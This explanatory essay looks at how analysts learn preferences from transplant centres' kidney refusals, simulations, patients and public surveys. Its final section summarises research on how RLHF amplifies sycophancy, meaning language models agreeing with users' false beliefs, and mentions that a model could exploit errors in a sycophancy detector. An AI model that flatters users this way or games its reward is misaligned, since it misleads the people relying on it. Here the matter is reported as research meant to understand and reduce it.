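When decisions and outcomes don't show why a centre refused a kidney, an analyst can ask the people involved. If surgeons said they would accept more kidneys from older donors without the ratings, the negative weight on donor age would look less like a medical judgement. But people's answers are also biased, in ways that depend on who is asking and what the respondent stands to gain.

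### The reasons centres record

Konigsburg (2021) explains in *Update to Refusal Codes* that federal rules already require centres to give a reason every time they decline an offer. Staff choose the reason from a menu of refusal codes and can add a second code. The old menu had 28 codes, but staff chose "donor age or quality" for 66% of refusals between July 2019 and June 2020. In December 2021 the network switched to 42 narrower codes.

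The table shows some of the reasons centres gave for declining kidneys over the next two years. The figures come from Zehner (2024), also titled *Update to Refusal Codes*, and cover only kidneys that some centre eventually accepted.

| Recorded reason | Share of kidney refusals |
|---|---|
| Too long on ice, actual or projected | 21.4% |
| Unacceptable test results | 15.4% |
| Donor's medical history | 11.6% |
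| Unacceptable biopsy | 10.9% |
| Anatomical damage or defect | 9.8% |
| Donor's age | 4.7% |
| Patient refused | 0.11% |
| Transplant team or facility unavailable | 0.07% |

Age alone accounts for less than 5%, so the old code was poor evidence that surgeons objected mainly to older donors. The most common reason, a long time on ice, is hard to interpret because earlier refusals by other centres often cause the delay. This code therefore partly reflects those refusals, whatever the motives behind them.

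The codes do carry some information. In the three-month edition of *Update to Refusal Codes*, Noreen-Burns (2022) found that centres blamed a pandemic-related problem with the donor for 19.2% of kidney refusals in the winter of 2021–22, compared with 3.8% over the full two years. King and colleagues studied centres without local competitors, using data from the old menu of codes. "Donor age or quality" accounted for 40% of refusals of the best kidneys and 79% of refusals of the worst.

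Other checks are less reassuring. Zehner, Wilson and McCharen (2023), in *Frequency of Organ Non-use Codes in OPTN Data*, compared centres' refusal codes with the reasons OPOs recorded when an organ went unused. When the OPO cited a kidney's biopsy, centres had mostly cited time on ice, although they had a code for bad biopsy results. Both could be right, since refusals come in over hours or days and some centres may answer before the biopsy result arrives. Husain and colleagues add that a decline often has several causes, while the records they used contain only one "primary" reason.

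The menu has no code for protecting the centre's own results. To report that motive, a surgeon would have to choose "other" and type it into a text box that UNOS staff review. The surgeon could truthfully cite the donor's age instead if an older kidney was unattractive because its failure would hurt the centre's rating. The codes can therefore help an analyst learn which features of an organ put surgeons off, but not why those features matter.

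Some menus of refusal reasons are more explicit about staffing. *Analysis of outcomes and reasons for refusing organs*, a Brazilian study, lists reasons that include a team being away at a congress and staff being on vacation. In the United States, the network's data committee concluded that the new refusal codes give better insight but need further refinement (OPTN, 2024).

### Offers without consequences

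In a simulation, clinicians can accept or decline an offer without affecting their centre's rating. Diwan, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Organ Offer Behavioral Research Enhances Transplant Surgeon Training*, sent ten hypothetical kidney offers to 21 faculty members and 48 surgical fellows before a training symposium. Three offers were based on kidneys that had worked for at least six years, three on kidneys that had failed within two, and three on kidneys that fell in between. The team sent one of the in-between offers twice to see whether people gave the same answer.

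Faculty accepted 75% of the offers and fellows 73%. Both groups accepted the best kidneys much more often than the dubious ones, though the fellows were less confident. Individual acceptance rates ranged from 30% to 100%, which Diwan and colleagues call substantial variation. These extremes are weaker evidence of disagreement than they seem, because each person responded to only ten offers. If everyone had the same 74% chance of accepting each offer, about three of the 69 participants would still accept all ten, and there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one participant accepted three or fewer.

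These acceptance rates are far above the 28% or so in Ng's records of real offers to the two highest-ranked patients. But the organisers chose the kidneys, and at least six of the nine had actually gone to a patient. A fair comparison would need the same surgeons' answers to similar real offers, which the study does not report.

Suppose such a comparison found that a surgeon accepted 73% of some class of kidneys in the simulation and 27% at work. R would fall from 1 to −1, but the penalty might not explain the whole difference of 2, because a simulation also leaves out the tired staff, the full operating theatre and the real patient who might die. The participants also knew they were in a training exercise and may have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted.

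Finding no gap would not rule out an effect of the penalty either, because surgeons whose caution has become a habit or a sincere belief would also be cautious in the simulation. This also limits what we can learn from the similar acceptance rates of faculty and fellows, since the fellows had trained at centres subject to the same ratings.

A better test would vary the penalty within the simulation. Half the surgeons could read that their centre was one failure away from a review, and the other half that its results were comfortably good. Fatigue and staffing would be the same for both groups. Surgeons might still guess the purpose of the test and hide their reaction, so a difference between the groups would be more informative than no difference.

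### What patients choose

Patients have more control over timing when a living donor offers them part of a liver. They can have the operation now or wait while their own liver still works. *Eliciting Patients' Revealed Preferences* uses this choice to infer how patients value different states of health. Its method, an inverse Markov decision process, is related to IRL and looks for the values that would make the patient's observed timing the best decision. According to the paper, asking patients abstract questions has significant drawbacks, and this method is an alternative.

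As a made-up example, suppose a transplant is worth ten healthy years to a patient, who has a 95% chance of still being fit for the same operation next year. Ignoring discounting, waiting is worth

u + 0.95 × 10

where u is the value of spending the coming year in the patient's present health. If the patient waits, this must be more than 10, so u must be above 0.5. The patient apparently values a year with the disease at more than half a healthy year.

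The inference depends on what the patient believes. A patient who thought the chance was 99% would wait even if u were only 0.2. The choice may not be the patient's alone, because doctors advise on it and the centre has to agree to operate. Penalised centres also did fewer living-donor transplants, so their incentives could influence this decision.

Patients' own decisions provide little evidence of how they value deceased donors' organs. In Zehner's data, centres recorded "candidate refused" for 7,162 of about 6.4 million kidney refusals. Centres often decline kidneys without telling patients, so the other refusals don't show that patients wanted those kidneys.

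Ladin and Kulkarni argue in *AOOS Reflects an Opportunity for Better, Inclusive, Policy-Making* that patients' preferences about organ quality, risk and timing change over months or years of waiting. Patients may have consented to a centre's approach at an evaluation years before their first offer. The editorial has no survey data on how patients weigh a longer wait against organ quality, but the claim is plausible because waiting becomes more dangerous as a patient gets sicker. If it is right, patients' answers to a questionnaire at the time of listing would gradually go out of date.

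Asking patients in advance can still help with specific choices. For example, centres obtain separate consent from patients willing to receive a kidney from a donor with hepatitis C. King and colleagues found that 41 of 61 such kidneys (67%) went to the centre's highest-ranked patient, compared with 32% of all kidneys. They suggest that the consent process helps because it limits the ranking to patients whom centres have identified as interested and likely to benefit. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some refusals happen because centres ask patients about their wishes too late.

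### Turning public opinion into weights

When policy-makers design the ranking itself, they also ask what the public values. The current lung policy scores each patient by a weighted sum of attributes such as medical urgency. Anagnostides and colleagues describe how the network set the weights using the analytic hierarchy process, a method based on pairwise comparisons. A similar policy for hearts is in development.

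In this method, people say how many times more important one attribute is than another. Suppose someone considers urgency three times as important as expected survival, survival twice as important as being close to the donor hospital, and urgency six times as important as closeness. These answers are consistent because 3 × 2 = 6, and they give weights in the ratio 6:2:1, or 67%, 22% and 11%. When answers conflict, the method calculates compromise weights. Ten attributes require 45 comparisons, and Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a full set would be too burdensome.

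They also argue that respondents have reasons to answer strategically. An urban centre could lose organs under a policy of sharing them over longer distances. A surgeon there who honestly held the view above might instead claim that closeness matters as much as urgency and that each matters three times as much as survival. That would raise the weight on closeness from 11% to 43%. Centres could also favour whichever survival period, one year or five, makes their own results look better.

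One example from Anagnostides and colleagues is a tentative heart survey that gave a weight of 13.9% to whether a patient had previously been a living donor, for instance of a kidney. They think the weight should be zero if the pool of patients is fixed, though they accept that rewarding donors might encourage more people to donate. Self-interest is a poor explanation for this weight, since presumably few heart patients have donated an organ and few respondents could gain from it. Respondents may have felt that people who give an organ deserve one in return.

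It is less clear that they understood what a weight of 13.9% would do. On a 100-point scale, a past donor would outrank an otherwise identical patient who scored up to 13.9 points more for urgency. Anagnostides and colleagues argue more broadly that such surveys should ask about ends rather than means, because few people can predict how a weight in a complicated system will affect deaths or waiting times. These researchers would ask people what results they want and have a computer find the policy that best achieves them. Asking people to choose between two patients has the same problem, because the choice doesn't show them a policy's long-term effects.

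This seems right for technical attributes, but some people care about the allocation procedure itself. They may think it fair for the person who has waited longest to go first, whatever the effect on survival. A survey that asked only about results could miss this view.

### How people reason about who gets a kidney

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the American public about who should receive a transplant. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee, discussed which facts about patients should count, and chose between two patients three times. The profiles gave the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of dependents, obesity, expected working hours and past serious crimes.

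People disagreed about which facts mattered and how. Most thought waiting time was relevant, but some saw it as a sign of medical need, some as a measure of suffering, and others as a matter of fairness. In the two comparisons everybody answered, the votes split 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

Models of such judgements commonly give each fact a fixed weight and add up the results, as most models of organ offers do. Some participants awarded points in roughly this way, but ten of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise didn't count equal changes in a fact equally. For example, some thought it mattered whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many. Suppose such a person gives a patient 2 points for having dependents, whether there is one or two. A straight line fitted to this person's points for zero, one and two dependents has a slope of 1, so it adds 1 point for each dependent, while the person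 would add 2 for the first and none for the second.

Participants also let one fact change the importance of another, such as by counting dependents only if they were young. One participant looked at years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close, much like the lexicographic reward fitted to liver allocation. A more flexible model could handle these patterns, but it would need more data from each person and might be harder to inspect.

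A more basic problem is that people change their minds. Four participants did so about a fact's relevance while explaining their reasons, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgements. One chose a patient and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A model that treats the final answer as a fixed preference leaves out this hesitation. It may also be unclear which answer to learn from, though one given after discussion seems a better guide to what someone wants on reflection.

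The sample was small and contained members of the public, so the proportions may not apply to surgeons. Participants also sometimes confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Still, the interviews are good evidence that a list of weights can misdescribe people's reasoning even when they answer sincerely.

Language models also have trouble with indecision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared their choices in simplified kidney dilemmas with human judgements. Further training on human answers improved agreement and made the models give undecided answers more often, but they still did not reliably do so when indecision was appropriate. The paper suggests training models to match the whole distribution of human choices instead of predicting a single answer. It also warns that wording and response format can change both people's and models' answers.

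### When raters train a language model

Language model developers use human judgements on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to a prompt and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward to these choices, then train the model to produce answers that score well. The usual formula for the choices, called Bradley–Terry, is the softmax rule, with R now the reward of one answer minus that of the other.

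Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a bias in raters' choices can affect the trained model. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. If raters prefer an answer that agrees with the belief over one that corrects it 60% of the time, the fitted reward for agreeing is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Training then magnifies the difference. In a simple case where all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections another,

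odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(k × reward gap)

where k is how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. Suppose the model originally agrees 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25, and k is 5. The odds rise to 1.9, so the trained model agrees 65% of the time. Raters with a mild preference for agreement have produced a model that usually agrees.

Counting how often raters favour agreement is not enough to predict this effect, because strong preferences influence the reward more than weak ones. Suppose that 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine of every ten pairs, and 95% prefer the correction in the tenth. The average log-odds of preferring agreement are 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94, or about −0.11, so the reward is higher for correction on average, even though most raters prefer agreement in most pairs.

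To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues used a set of prompts that each contained a user's mistake. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on about 30 to 40% of the prompts. When they generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest. Stronger optimisation therefore helps when the reward favours the truth, as it often does.

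Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would bring agreement back to 20%. They prove that the right penalty prevents training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. Using the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model might learn to exploit the detector's errors.

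A reward inferred from a transplant centre's decisions reflects the centre's fear of penalties in much the same way. In both cases, a system that pursues the reward can behave more extremely than the people it learned from, as when a 60% preference for agreement led a system to agree habitually.

The causes differ, however. A surgeon's refusal can protect the hospital from a regulator's penalty, and the surgeon might decide differently without that penalty. In Shapira and colleagues' account, the raters' bias comes from their own beliefs or their preference for supportive answers, so there is no outside penalty to remove. Some of that preference may be a value worth keeping, since people reasonably want to hear bad news kindly.

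The bias is also easier to measure in raters than in surgeons. Developers can use questions with known answers and check whether raters reward a false one. Nobody knows the correct amount of risk for a surgeon to accept when offered a doubtful kidney for a particular patient. An analyst who wanted to subtract the effect of the penalty would first have to estimate it, for instance by comparing decisions made under different rules.
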